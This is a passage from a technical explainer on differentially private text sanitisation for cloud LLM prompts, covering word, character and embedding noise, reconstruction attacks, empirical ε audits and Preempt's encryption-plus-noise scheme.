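1. Look up the word's embedding in a public table.
2. Draw a random vector, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε · length), and add it to the embedding.
3. Find the word in the vocabulary whose embedding is closest to the resulting point.
4. Put that word in place of the original.

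The software draws the noise vector by picking a random direction and then a random length, which averages n/ε for an embedding of n numbers. With 300 numbers and ε = 23, the average length is about 13. Embeddings with more numbers therefore need more noise at the same ε, which is one reason the values of ε for this method look so large.

The method satisfies metric differential privacy because of the triangle inequality. For any point z and any two words w and w′, the distances from z to the two words differ by at most d(w, w′), so the probability density at z under one word is at most e^(ε·d(w, w′)) times the density under the other. Choosing the nearest word is post-processing, so it cannot weaken this bound. For a whole text, the distances between corresponding words add up.

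Because the meaning of ε depends on the embedding model, Feyisetan and colleagues suggest choosing it by simulation. They ran the method 1,000 times on each word and recorded how often the word came back unchanged and how many different words came out. With one 50-dimensional embedding model at ε = 5, every word produced at least 300 different outputs, and none came back unchanged more than 500 times. At a setting where words came back unchanged 50 times on average, "hockey" turned into words such as "futsal" and "broomball". When the average was 300, the replacements included "nhl".

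The method replaces each word without considering the words around it, which damages the grammar. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a restaurant review that opens "Went for a casual happy hour and thoroughly enjoyed", which became "stayed over a casual happy hour move thoroughly celebrated" at ε = 8. The method also needs a vocabulary entry for every word. A record number such as 5830217 is unlikely to have one, so the user needs another rule for it.

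### Sampling a replacement directly

It is also possible to skip the noisy vector and pick the replacement from a list of probabilities. The general recipe is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published in 2007. It gives each possible output y a score u(x, y) for the input x and chooses y with probability proportional to

e^(ε · u(x, y) / 2Δ)

where Δ is the most that the score of any one output can change when the input changes. The 2 is there because a change of input affects the probability twice, once through the output's own weight and once through the sum of all weights, by which the software divides.

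SanText, Yue and colleagues' method, scores each possible replacement by the negative of its embedding distance from the original word, so the probability of replacing x with y is proportional to e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2). Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and "nurse" was at distance 2 from "doctor" and 6 from "harbour". At ε = 1 the weights are 1 for "nurse", 0.37 for "doctor" and 0.05 for "harbour", so SanText would keep "nurse" 71% of the time and replace it with "doctor" 26% of the time and "harbour" 4%. It can calculate these probabilities once for the whole vocabulary and reuse them. On one collection of film review sentences, SanText took about 2 minutes, while Feyisetan and colleagues' method, which searches for the nearest word every time, took 117.

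A real vocabulary has thousands of words as unrelated to "nurse" as "harbour" is. If 10,000 of them are at distance 6, instead of one, their small weights add up to about 500. "Nurse" then stays unchanged only 0.2% of the time and is almost always replaced by an unrelated word.

*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) describes CusText, a method that divides the vocabulary into small groups. The software groups a word with the K − 1 words most similar to it, removes the group from the vocabulary and repeats until every word has a group. It then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a replacement from the word's own group, with closer words more likely.

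The replacement is always a related word, but the guarantee is narrower than it looks because Chen and colleagues define ε only for words in the same group. The groups are public, so the provider knows which group the original word came from. If K is 20 and a diagnosis belongs to a group of neurological disorders, the provider knows that the patient has one of those 20 disorders, whatever the value of ε. A single word left over at the end of the grouping forms its own group and never changes. The ε of CusText therefore can't be compared with that of SanText, where any word can replace any other.

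Both methods have a variant that changes fewer common words. SanText+ often leaves the most frequent words unchanged, and CusText+ does not change function words such as "the". Other mechanisms go further and target their noise at names and other detected entities.

### Paraphrasing with a local model

Replacing words one at a time keeps their number and order, which can reveal a lot about the original, whereas a paraphrase can change both. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a small language model, trained to paraphrase, whose ordinary sampling step also serves as a privacy mechanism. Utpala and colleagues' method, DP-Prompt, skips the special training and asks an existing model for a paraphrase.

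The model runs on the user's device and writes the paraphrase token by token. Before each softmax, the software clips the token scores to a fixed range, from b₁ to b₂, and divides them by the temperature, T. The user then sends the paraphrase to the cloud model in place of the original.

Softmax with a temperature has the same form as the exponential mechanism, with the model's scores as u. *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) gives the resulting privacy parameter for one token as

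ε = 2Δ / T

where Δ is the width of the score range, b₂ − b₁. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the original document has less influence on the choice of token. For a paraphrase of n tokens, composition gives a total of 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T. That total protects the whole document, because it limits how much more likely the paraphrase is under one document than under any other.

The total ε is very large. With scores clipped to a range of width 50 and a temperature of 1, ε is 100 per token, or 15,000 for a paraphrase of 150 tokens. A width of 5 reduces the total to 1,500, but *DP-Fusion* (2025) describes the text at that width as essentially unusable. Some papers, such as *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026), state ε for a single token, so a reader has to multiply it by the output length to compare it with a per-document figure.

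The guarantee also depends on whether the software clips the scores, because without clipping they have no useful limit. Utpala and colleagues ran their main experiments without clipping, partly because ChatGPT does not reveal its scores. They argue that LDP still holds because computers store numbers with finite precision. This is true, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful. Their open models used 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,504, so at a temperature of 1 the limit on ε would be about 262,000 per token.

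Many programs sample only from the 40 or so highest-scoring tokens, which improves the writing but removes the differential privacy guarantee. A token outside the top 40 for one document has zero probability of being chosen, but it may be likely for another document. If that token appears, the provider can rule out the first document.

The paraphrasing model must also run somewhere the user trusts. Utpala and colleagues got their best results with ChatGPT, but point out that sending the original text to a hosted model reveals what the user wants to keep private.

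A fluent paraphrase can also keep the facts the user wanted to hide. ChatGPT's paraphrase of the restaurant review, at a temperature of 1.5, still mentioned the seared tuna and the exact price of the club soda. Utpala and colleagues designed DP-Prompt to hide who wrote a text, and warn that it may leave postcodes or bank details in place. If a paraphrase of the clinic's note still mentioned a harbour pilot with stiff-person syndrome, it would hide little more than the clinic's writing style.

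### Noising the vectors of a split model

The methods so far all send text. In split inference, the device can instead send embeddings, or the hidden states after the first few layers. It adds noise to them first because the server could otherwise recover the text.

*Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. DP-Forward adds noise to the token embeddings before sending them. Split-and-Denoise does the same under metric differential privacy, then runs a small model on the user's device to remove some of the noise's effect from the server's output. It works for classification but is not suitable for generating text, and it sends a lot of data. A 1,024-token prompt for Llama 3 8B takes over 16 MB, because each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers of 32 bits.

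Gu and colleagues' own system, DEL, shrinks the data and adds the noise in the same step:

1. The device converts each token to its embedding.
2. A small encoder compresses the embedding by a factor of 32, from 4,096 numbers to 128 for Llama 3 8B. Each number v lies between −c and c, where c is 0.05.
3. The device randomly rounds each number to one of 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels between −A and A, where A is at least c.
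4. The server expands the result to the original size with a matching decoder.
5. The server puts a "soft prompt" in front of it, a series of vectors trained to help the model cope with the noise, and runs the model.

With n = 1, the rounding is a weighted coin toss between two levels. The device sends A with probability (A + v)/(2A) and −A otherwise. If A is 1 and v is 0.05, it sends 1 with probability 52.5% and −1 with probability 47.5%. The values the server's decoder receives are still right on average, but a single toss reveals very little. A larger A brings the probabilities closer to 50% and gives more privacy. At one bit per number, each token takes 16 bytes, so the prompt that took 16 MB now takes about 16 KB.

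DEL measures privacy with a number μ instead of ε. It guarantees that telling two inputs apart is about as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1, an observer choosing between two equally likely inputs would be right at most about 69% of the time. In Gu and colleagues' tests on generated text, where they report μ, it ranges from 20 to 60. At those values, the guarantee does not rule out an observer telling two known candidates apart with near-certainty, much like the factor of 2 × 10¹⁴ for characters. They compare methods by how well attacks succeed.

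Sending noised embeddings instead of words gives the model more detail to work with when it answers, because software has not rounded each embedding to a word. Sending embeddings does not by itself hide more from the server, which can look up the vocabulary entry nearest to each one, the same step that Feyisetan and colleagues' method performs on the device.

All three systems need the provider's cooperation. The server has to accept vectors instead of text, and the provider has to give users the embedding table or the first layers of the model. For DEL, the provider also trains the encoder, decoder and soft prompt, and distributes the encoder to users. A comparison in *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists DP-Forward and Split-and-Denoise as tied to a particular model, while CusText and DP-Prompt work with any model that accepts text.

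## Setting the noise level: accuracy lost against text recovered

A user who adds noise to a prompt has to choose ε. At values that leave the text usable, the formal limit on what an attacker can learn is usually too loose to guide the choice, so researchers rely on experiments. They add noise to a set of texts at several values of ε, then measure how much of the original an attacker recovers and how much worse the model's answers become.

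### Restored words in clinical notes and emails

Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested their character-level method on 1,304 clinical records, with about 22 identifiers each, and on 10,000 Enron emails, with about eight each. They counted the words in these identifiers (names, addresses, phone numbers and so on) as sensitive and all other words as ordinary. They then gave the noised text to GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 8B and told the model to restore and summarize it. The model restores the text for the user, but it also stands in for an attacker, because the provider can read whatever the model restores.

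The table gives the share of words in the clinical records that GPT-4o mini restored exactly. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that the noise leaves a random six-character word unchanged.

| ε per character | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored | Random six-character word unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 43% | 6% | 5% |
| 5.5 | 70% | 18% | 14% |
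| 6 | 83% | 34% | 29% |
| 6.5 | 89% | 64% | 46% |
| 7 | 92% | 74% | 61% |
| 8 | 95% | 85% | 83% |

The useful range of ε is narrow. At ε = 4 the model restores almost nothing, and at 6.5 it restores most of the identifiers. The gap between the shares of ordinary and sensitive words restored is widest around 5.5, but raising ε from there to 6 nearly doubles the share of sensitive words restored. Even at 5.5, the model would restore about four identifiers in a record with 22 one-word identifiers.

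The team measured usefulness by comparing a summary of the restored text with a summary of the original, scoring the similarity of their embeddings from 0 to 100. At ε = 5.5 the score was about 80, although 30% of the ordinary words were not restored. Llama 3.1 8B is worse at restoring text, so the team recommends ε = 6 for it. At that setting, the summaries scored about 75 and the model restored about 30% of the sensitive words.

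Batan Arachchige and colleagues conclude that models recover sensitive words at close to the rate for random strings, which would mean that the model learns little beyond what the noise leaves intact. The table roughly supports this conclusion up to ε = 6, but not above it. If chance alone explained the 18% recovery rate at ε = 5.5, it could explain at most 50% at ε = 6.5, regardless of word length. GPT-4o mini restored 64%, so it must have worked out some identifiers from context.

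The team found no consistent link between a word's frequency and its recovery, although they had expected rare words to be the hardest to restore. They attribute the differences in recovery to how far the sentence narrows the options. "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" can hardly be anything but "Please call a doctor". When "Chervy" becomes "Ch%r$y", the reader can tell that it is a name, but Cherry, Charly and Sherry fit as well. Similarly, the models restored cities and states more often than streets, and they also did better on hospitals, whose names tend to have a standard form. They restored full names less often than single names.

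Asking GPT-4o mini to improve its own restoration made little difference. At ε = 5.5, a second attempt raised the share of sensitive words restored from 17.9% to 19.3%.

### Near misses and partial numbers

These percentages count a word as restored only if it matches the original exactly. If the model turns the noised form of "Stevenson" into "Stephenson", the word counts as protected. But "Stephenson" would be very useful to someone trying to identify the patient, so the exact-match score overstates the protection.

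The problem is worse for numbers. Take a ten-digit phone number at ε = 5.5. Each digit survives with probability 0.72, so the whole number survives only 4% of the time, and exact matching counts it as protected in the other 96% of cases. However, about seven of the ten digits survive on average, and the provider can usually tell which ones. When the software changes a digit, it picks one of 93 other characters, only nine of which are digits. About 90% of the changed digits therefore become letters or punctuation marks, which show the provider where the gaps are. The probability that a position still shows a digit is

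0.7246 + 0.2754 × 9/93 = 0.7513

and the probability that this digit is the right one is 0.7246 / 0.7513, or about 96%.

In about three cases out of four, every digit that appears is correct. The provider then has two or three missing digits to fill in, which typically leaves 100 to 1,000 possible numbers out of ten billion. If the provider has a list of 10,000 phone numbers that includes the patient's, the patient's will almost always be the only match.

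Both restoring models date from 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026. No model can recover the random digits of a phone number once the noise has destroyed them, but for names and ordinary words the percentages in the table are better read as a minimum. Batan Arachchige and colleagues argue that if a strong language model cannot restore a word, no other method is likely to, and they advise choosing ε against a strong model even when the user's own provider runs a weaker one. A provider that stores noised prompts can also try to restore them later with a better model.

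### Comparison with word-level noise and Presidio

The same team compared their method with the word-level method of Feyisetan and colleagues, which adds noise to embeddings, and with the redaction tool Presidio. Since ε means different things for characters and words, and Presidio has no ε, they plotted the similarity of the summaries against the share of sensitive words that the model failed to restore. For all three methods, they gave the model the same instruction to repair the text before summarising it.

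At similar levels of protection, character-level noise tended to preserve the summaries better than word-level noise. The model can often repair a misspelt word because the error is visible, but a replaced word can look like part of the original text, as when "harbour pilot" becomes "airport captain", leaving the model no sign that it needs correcting.

Presidio also kept the summaries close to the originals, because it leaves most of the text alone. It has only one setting in this test, so a user cannot trade some quality for more protection. Any identifier it misses stays fully readable, and the team gives "j.holmes ext 74219" as a type of reference it might miss. Character-level noise would probably damage that reference, but it would damage the rest of the note too. The test therefore favours noise when identifiers are unusual and the task can tolerate errors. It does not show that noise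 is generally better than redaction, especially as the exact-match measure makes noise look safer than it is.

### The best guess at a replaced word

An attacker does not have to ask a chatbot to repair the text. Tong and colleagues turned their formula for the best guess, which combines the method's replacement probabilities, the frequency of each word and the surrounding text, into a practical reconstruction attack:

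1. The attacker collects about 1,000 sentences similar to the target text and counts how often each word appears.
2. Using these counts and the published replacement probabilities, the attacker lists the ten most likely originals for each noised word.
3. The attacker noises the collected sentences and trains a small language model, BERT, to judge whether a candidate fits its noised surroundings.
4. For each word, the attacker chooses the candidate with the highest combined score.

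The team ran the attack on film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset after adding noise with CusText+, which replaces each word with one from a small group of similar words. At ε = 4, the attack recovered 50.3% of the tokens that CusText+ treats as sensitive, about 46% more than the best earlier attack. The team estimates that the best possible attack would recover 52.5%. This figure isn't exact because nobody has found a practical way to compute the exact probability of the surrounding text.

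Context added little to the attack, which still recovered 47.0% when the list had only one candidate and BERT had nothing to choose between. Most of its success came from word frequencies and the replacement probabilities, which the provider knows. CusText+ makes the attack easier because the attacker only has to choose among the words in one small group. The full attack took less than 25 minutes per 1,000 tokens, so the time required would not stop a provider.

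### Restoring whole passages with a language model

Larger language models can use more context than BERT, and some have memorised facts about the subject of the text. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) noised 284 short Wikipedia passages with Feyisetan and colleagues' method and asked language models to restore them. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of passages in which the model recovered at least one identifier that the noise had removed, and the second is the share of all removed identifiers that it recovered.

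| Model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% / 0.4% | 38% / 7% | 63% / 18% |
| GPT-4o | 6% / 0.7% | 65% / 17% | 91% / 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% / 1% | 77% / 27% | 94% / 56% |

Newer and larger models mostly recovered more text, except at ε = 4, where none recovered much. But the team assumed that the models had seen these passages in training, so the results overstate how much they would recover from a private document. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the noise removed the host city and the previous winner's name, and several models supplied both. They could hardly have done that from the noised text alone, and no model has memorised the clinic's note about Joan Hebden.

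In a second experiment, closer to the clinic's situation, the team trained open models on pairs of noised and original texts and tested them on unseen passages. OPT-6.7B, an older open model, recovered at least one identifier in 4% of the passages at ε = 4, 45% at ε = 8 and 64% at ε = 12. It recovered only 8.5% of the removed identifiers at ε = 8, but a single name can be enough to identify a patient.

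Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested whether restoring noised text helps an attacker identify its author. They used four word-level methods to add noise to restaurant and business reviews, mental health forum posts and Enron emails. They then gave a language model three pairs of noised and original texts as examples and asked it to restore the rest.

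Restoring noised emails with GPT-4o mini helped an attacker who had trained on ordinary Enron emails, but not one who had trained on noised emails. The first attacker scored 38 out of 100 at identifying who wrote unaltered emails. Noise from Feyisetan and colleagues' method at ε = 20 cut the score to 15, but restoration raised it to 29 because it made the text look more like what the attacker had trained on. The attacker who had trained on noised emails scored 33 before restoration and 31 after it.

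Restoration made the attack on the reviews harder. At ε = 1, an attacker who had trained on noised reviews scored 74 at naming their authors, but only 26 when GPT-4o mini had rewritten both the training texts and the target texts. The noise left the model little of the original to work with, and its rewrite hid the remaining traces of the author's style.

Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that users restore the text themselves before releasing it. They recommend noising it at a fairly low ε, testing several language models for their effect on privacy and usefulness, rewriting the text with the best one, and releasing only the rewrite. Because the rewriting model receives only the noised text, this is post-processing and the formal guarantee still holds. The rewrite also changes the number of words, which word-by-word replacement reveals. For a cloud prompt, the user would need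 to run the rewriting model locally or keep the noised text from the provider in some other way, since a provider that has it can ignore the rewrite.

Rewriting the noised text can hide errors as well as names. One Enron email proposed a weekend in Bolinas, California, after a friend's birthday. After noise at ε = 20 and restoration by GPT-4o mini, the email said the trip was "tomorrow", before the delivery of a birthday gift, and also mentioned going to the mountains on the eleventh. A reader of the noised version would have seen something was wrong, but the restored version reads like a normal email.

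### Measuring ε instead of trusting the stated value

Attack rates are hard to compare across studies because each uses its own texts, attackers and definition of success. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test, the Text Distinguishability Audit (TeDA). It is based on the definition of local differential privacy, which limits how well an observer can tell two inputs apart.

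Each round of the test starts with two texts. The software picks one at random and noises it, and an attacker who sees the result and both originals has to say which one it came from. If the method satisfies ε-LDP, the attacker can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. Turning this round, an attacker who is right with probability p shows that ε must be at least

ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50%, the same as a coin toss, gives 0. A rate of 75% gives 1.1, the same as the randomised survey in which people tell the truth 75% of the time, and 99% gives 4.6. The team ran 10,000 rounds for each setting and used a cautious lower estimate of the success rate, so even an attacker that was always right would give only about 7.5. The attacker was either the language model Qwen3-8B or a program that picked the original whose embedding was closer to that of the noised text. For the main test,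 the team chose pairs of dissimilar texts, which are easier to tell apart.

Six methods were tested on four collections of short texts, with stated ε up to 2,500. ADePT and DP-BART turn a sentence into an embedding, add noise and generate a new sentence from the result. Their measured ε stayed close to zero, even though a stated ε of 1,000 formally allows an attacker to be right practically every time. The other four methods had much higher measured ε, which generally rose with the stated ε. Of these, DP-Prompt, DP-Paraphrase and DP-MLM choose each output token at random, while DP-ST replaces short statements that it extracts from the text.

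At a stated ε of 1,000, three methods gave very different versions of a drug review that began "I've only used it once and it helped!" DP-Prompt changed only the capital letters. DP-ST reduced the review to "I have used it." ADePT returned unrelated words, starting with "sues run barcelona because".

Part of the explanation is that the methods state ε for different units. ADePT and DP-BART state it for a sentence, while the token-based methods state it for each token, so the token-based totals for a sentence are much larger. DP-ST states it for an extracted statement, which lies between the two. But when the team converted the token-based values into totals per sentence on one collection, the ranking stayed much the same. The formal limit is also looser for some methods than for others, and the language model that writes the output has a separate effect.

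DP-BART's measured ε was lower at a stated ε of 2,500 than at 1,000, although the higher setting adds less noise. The team traced this to the model that turns the embedding back into words, which often produced memorised, generic text instead of the user's sentence. DP-Paraphrase had a flat curve because its small paraphrasing model mostly ignored the input at every setting. When the team attacked the noised embeddings of ADePT and DP-BART directly, the attacker could tell the inputs apart almost every time at the higher values of ε, so the weak text generator was hiding information that the noise had left in place. In split inference, the server receives the noised embeddings, so a weak text generator would not hide that information from it.

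A low measured ε can therefore mean that the method protects the text well, or that it discards the text. The measured ε is also a lower bound, since a better attacker might tell the texts apart more often. TeDA is still useful for comparing methods, because it applies the same attacker to all of them. The values changed with the number of candidates and how similar they were, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Each method took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

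### Embedding noise that changes nothing

Even at the same ε, two implementations of the same method can give different results. In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of Feyisetan and colleagues' experiments. In most of them, an exact search for the word nearest to the noised embedding returned the original word 99% of the time. Carpentier and colleagues suspect that the original team used a faster approximate search, which sometimes returns a close word instead of the closest.

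A large amount of noise can have so little effect because its direction is random. At ε = 23 in 300 dimensions, the noise has an average length of about 13, but the part of it pointing towards any particular word is typically only about 13/√300, or 0.75. Another word becomes the nearest only if the part pointing towards it is more than half its distance from the original word, so a word whose closest neighbours are several units away will usually come back unchanged.

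Both kinds of search satisfy the same metric guarantee at the same ε, but one replaces words and the other leaves most of them unchanged. Carpentier and colleagues used a repaired version, which finds the nearest word and then makes a second random draw that favours that word's close neighbours. Users should run a noising tool on sample text and count the unchanged words before relying on a published ε.

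### What the noise costs in accuracy

Noise can make text almost useless even for classification, which looks like the easiest task because a model only has to choose from a short list of labels. In Meisenbacher and colleagues' test on reviews, the F1 score for telling positive from negative was 95.7 on the original text and about 93 on noised text. But most of the reviews were positive, so always answering "positive" would score about the same as using the noised text.

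The forum posts are more informative. Classifiers that sorted the posts into four mental health topics scored 71.8 on the originals. With Feyisetan and colleagues' method, they scored 63.4 at ε = 1 and 68.5 at ε = 20. Restoring the text with GPT-4o mini, which may improve privacy, lowered these scores to 53.5 and 56.8. Another method, 1-Diffractor, kept the full score at ε = 2 but barely changed the text. On the Enron emails at the same setting, an attacker trained on noised emails scored 37 at naming the author, compared with 38 on the originals.

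Li and colleagues found the same trade-off. The methods with a measured ε near zero did the most damage to classifiers trained on their output. The token-based methods did less damage, but they made a reviewer's gender easier to infer.

Summaries need more of the text than classification does, and the results depend heavily on the method and on ε. Character-level noise at ε = 5.5 kept the summary score at about 80. Carpentier and colleagues tested the repaired word-level method on summarising and translating text, and at ε = 35 none of their five small and two large language models produced a useful result. In their example, an invented profile of a woman called Emily Carter becomes a string of unrelated fragments at ε = 35, some of them unprintable. At ε = 100 the profile is readable, but it still contains her full street address, her birth date is wrong by one day, and her social security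 number has one wrong digit. The profile is still easy to recognise, but a model could not rely on any of its details.

The same ε can also leave one prompt useful and ruin another, so a user cannot predict the quality of the answer from ε alone. Carpentier and colleagues propose that the user first run the task on both the original and the noised prompt with a small local model of at most a billion parameters. A predictor then uses measures such as the similarity between the two results to estimate how well the large cloud model would do with the noised prompt. If the estimate is poor, the user doesn't send the noised prompt, and the small model answers from the original. Compared with predicting from ε alone, this avoided wasting up to 20% of the prompts.

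Open-ended writing is the hardest case because the answer has to repeat and build on particular details. A summary of Joan Hebden's note can leave out a garbled date and still score well for similarity, but a letter to her employer needs the right date, hours and salary. Character-level noise might turn her record number into obvious nonsense, which the clinic can correct, but a word-level method or a fluent restoration could change "halve her working hours" to "increase her working hours" without any sign of an error. Embedding similarity is a poor test of such a letter because a version with one wrong instruction is still very similar to a correct one.

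*Cape*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, can reduce these problems by changing how the software picks a replacement word in two ways. First, it scores each candidate on context as well as similarity to the original word, so the replacement is more likely to suit the sentence. Second, it divides the vocabulary into buckets for sampling. This addresses the weakness of SanText, where 10,000 unrelated words with a weight of 0.05 each can together outweigh the original word. If the software chose a bucket first, and those words shared one bucket with a weight of 0.05, it would rarely pick any of them.

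The paper reports a better balance between privacy and usefulness than earlier methods on several datasets, and its approach needs few changes to existing services. The approach still requires choosing ε, and making good replacements more likely also leaves an attacker fewer plausible originals to consider.

### Choosing ε by testing it

No published value of ε will suit every user, because the result depends on the text, the noising software, the task and the attacker. A user can instead find a value by experiment:

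1. **Collect test texts.** Use texts similar to the real ones, with invented names, numbers and other secrets, since the test sends the originals to the cloud model for comparison. Include the kinds of detail that matter most, such as diagnoses and job titles as well as names.
2. **Set the limits first.** Decide how often an attacker may recover a secret, and how many errors the task can tolerate. Setting these limits after seeing the results makes it tempting to accept whatever the tool achieves.
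3. **Check the software.** Noise the texts at several values of ε and count how many words or characters stay the same. For a character-level method, steps of 0.5 between 4 and 7 are a reasonable start.
4. **Run the real task.** Compare the answers with those from the original texts, and check names, figures and instructions one by one. Run each prompt several times, because the noise differs each time.
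5. **Attack the noised texts.** Give the strongest available language model the noising method, the value of ε and a few pairs of noised and original texts. Ask it to restore the rest. Count near misses and partly recovered numbers as well as exact matches.
6. **Try a short list.** Give the attacker a list of possible patients or customers and ask which one each text is about. This tests for a provider that already has some information, which exact matching ignores.
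7. **Choose the value.** Take the highest ε at which the attacks stay within the limit, and check whether the answers are good enough there. If they are not, noising does not suit the task.

If an attacker recovers none of 300 test secrets, the true recovery rate could still be about 1%, and with only 30 secrets it could be about 10%. For a clinic that sends thousands of notes, even a 1% rate means the provider could read dozens of names.

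The user's test should also match how the tool works in practice. If the tool adds fresh noise each time a conversation is resent, the attacker in the test should receive all the versions. And since the provider may keep the prompts, a noise level that only just passes against today's strongest model could fail against a later one.

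## Noising only the sensitive parts

Adding noise to a whole text also damages the ordinary words the model needs to understand its task, such as "halve" in the clinic's note. Several systems avoid this by first searching for sensitive items, as redaction software does, and then applying a formal protection method mainly to them.

### Encrypting names and noising salaries

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensitive items by what the language model needs from them. The model usually needs only something of the right form for a name or a credit card number, but it needs a value close to the true one for an age or a salary. The system, also written Preempt, runs on hardware the user trusts. A named-entity recogniser finds the items and labels their types, using the context to tell an age of 53 from a house number.

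When only the format of a sensitive value matters, Preempt uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a seven-digit number into another seven-digit number instead of the random-looking bytes that ordinary encryption produces. Each key defines a secret shuffle of all the numbers of that length, and the same key reverses it. Joan Hebden's record number, 5830217, might become 2094476. For names, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use lists of 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, each numbered from 000 to 999. A full name becomes six digits, which the software encrypts and converts back into a different name.

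When the answer arrives, the recogniser finds the names and numbers in it and the software decrypts them. It needs only the key, not a table of stand-ins, so it can restore answers in any order. There are some catches:

- A name outside the list takes the place of the last entry, so the software has to remember it after all.
- The recogniser can miss odd stand-ins in the answer, such as "Paradise Arnoldo", which then stay there.
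- If the answer gives the phone number of a patients' charity, the software may "decrypt" it into a wrong number, unless it has the original prompt to check against.
- With one fixed key, Joan gets the same stand-in every time, so the provider can link her requests. A thief with the key could also decrypt the names and numbers in every stored prompt, whereas a table made for one conversation exposes only that conversation.

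Where the value matters, Preempt uses metric differential privacy, under which protection between two values fades as they grow further apart. It replaces the true value x with a value i, with probability proportional to

e^(−|x − i| · ε / 2t)

where t is the number of such values in the prompt, which share the total ε. The user can tell the software how values are related. If a prompt gives both a monthly and an annual salary, Preempt noises the monthly figure and multiplies the result by 12, so the two still agree and use up ε only once. Nothing can reverse the noise, so the noised values stay in the answer.

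### Who earns more?

In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' example, a user writes that Adam earns $80,000 and Bob earns $60,000, and asks who earns more. Preempt sends "Jane earns $82,744, and Will earns $58,634". The model answers that Jane earns more, and Preempt changes "Jane" back to "Adam".

The noise moved the salaries by $2,744 and $1,366, far less than the $20,000 between them. Shifts of this size are typical if the total ε is 0.002 per dollar, which gives an average shift of about $2,000. The order reverses if the noise closes the gap and goes past it. For a gap g and an average shift s, the probability is about

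½ · (1 + g/2s) · e^(−g/s)

| Gap between the salaries | Chance that the order reverses |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| $10,000 | 1.2% |
| $5,000 | 9% |
| $2,000 | 28% |
| $1,000 | 38% |

The more values a prompt contains, the more noise each one gets. With ten salaries instead of two, the noise shifts each salary by $10,000 on average, and two salaries that are $20,000 apart swap order 14% of the time.

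With two salaries at this setting, any output is at most about 1.65 times as likely when the true salary is $80,000 as when it is $81,000, but it can be about 22,000 times as likely when the true salary is $80,000 as when it is $60,000. The provider sees the same figures as the model, so the model can compare two salaries reliably only if the provider can also tell them apart. At ε = 1 per dollar, the average shift would be $4, which would preserve the order of almost any two salaries but hide almost nothing about them.

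Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a limit on an attacker's advantage in telling two prompts apart, where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right. For noised values the limit is e^(lε), where l is the largest difference between the paired values, but this is never below 1, so it rules nothing out. The metric guarantee is more useful. If one person's value is equally likely to be $80,000 or $81,000, the guarantee at the setting above means an observer can pick the right one at most 73% of the time. The actual rate is about 61%, because the noise is stronger than the guarantee requires.

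This method suits Joan's salary less well because her letter needs an exact figure, and the placeholder AMOUNT_1 already allows for one without revealing her salary.

### Translation, retrieval and long documents

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared Preempt with PAPILLON, a 2024 system in which a small local model rewrites the request without the private details before sending it to the cloud. In the translation test, GPT-4o translated single sentences, most of which contained one or two private items. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1.

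| Language and private item | Original text | Preempt | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, names | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
| German, ages | 0.243 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| German, amounts of money | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| French, names | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.290 |
| French, ages | 0.480 | 0.479 | 0.409 |
| French, amounts of money | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |

Preempt reduced accuracy only slightly in the test. However, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues restored names and amounts by looking them up instead of having the recogniser find them in the translation, so the scores don't include errors the recogniser might have made at that step.

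For retrieval, the model answered questions from a short passage. With Preempt, it got all 20 comparisons of figures such as card balances right at ε = 1, and all 30 questions about customer orders. With only 50 questions, the true error rate could still be about 6%. A further test on 31 questions supports the use of format-preserving encryption. The model answered all 31 correctly when the stand-ins had the right form, but only 77% when they had the wrong length and 71% when they were random strings.

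Preempt's long-document test used summaries of books and films, averaging 534 words, with the characters' names encrypted. GPT-4o's answers from the encrypted text had a similarity of 0.934 to its answers from the original, compared with 0.854 for PAPILLON and about 0.15 for an unrelated answer. Preempt found 92% of the characters' names.

In the translation test, Preempt also caught 97% of the private items, compared with 71% for PAPILLON. PAPILLON's local model sometimes dropped the task along with the names. When it was supposed to request a translation of a sentence about an executed Iranian teenager, it requested information on international law instead. In the long-document test, 80% of PAPILLON's prompts still named characters, and GPT-4o could often answer because it already knew the stories. The Preempt paper acknowledges that a better setup might improve PAPILLON's results.

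The loss of accuracy from noise is clearer in calculations. On questions about company accounts, with every figure except the years noised, GPT-4o's median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 2.4% at ε = 2, compared with zero on the original figures.

### More noise for riskier words

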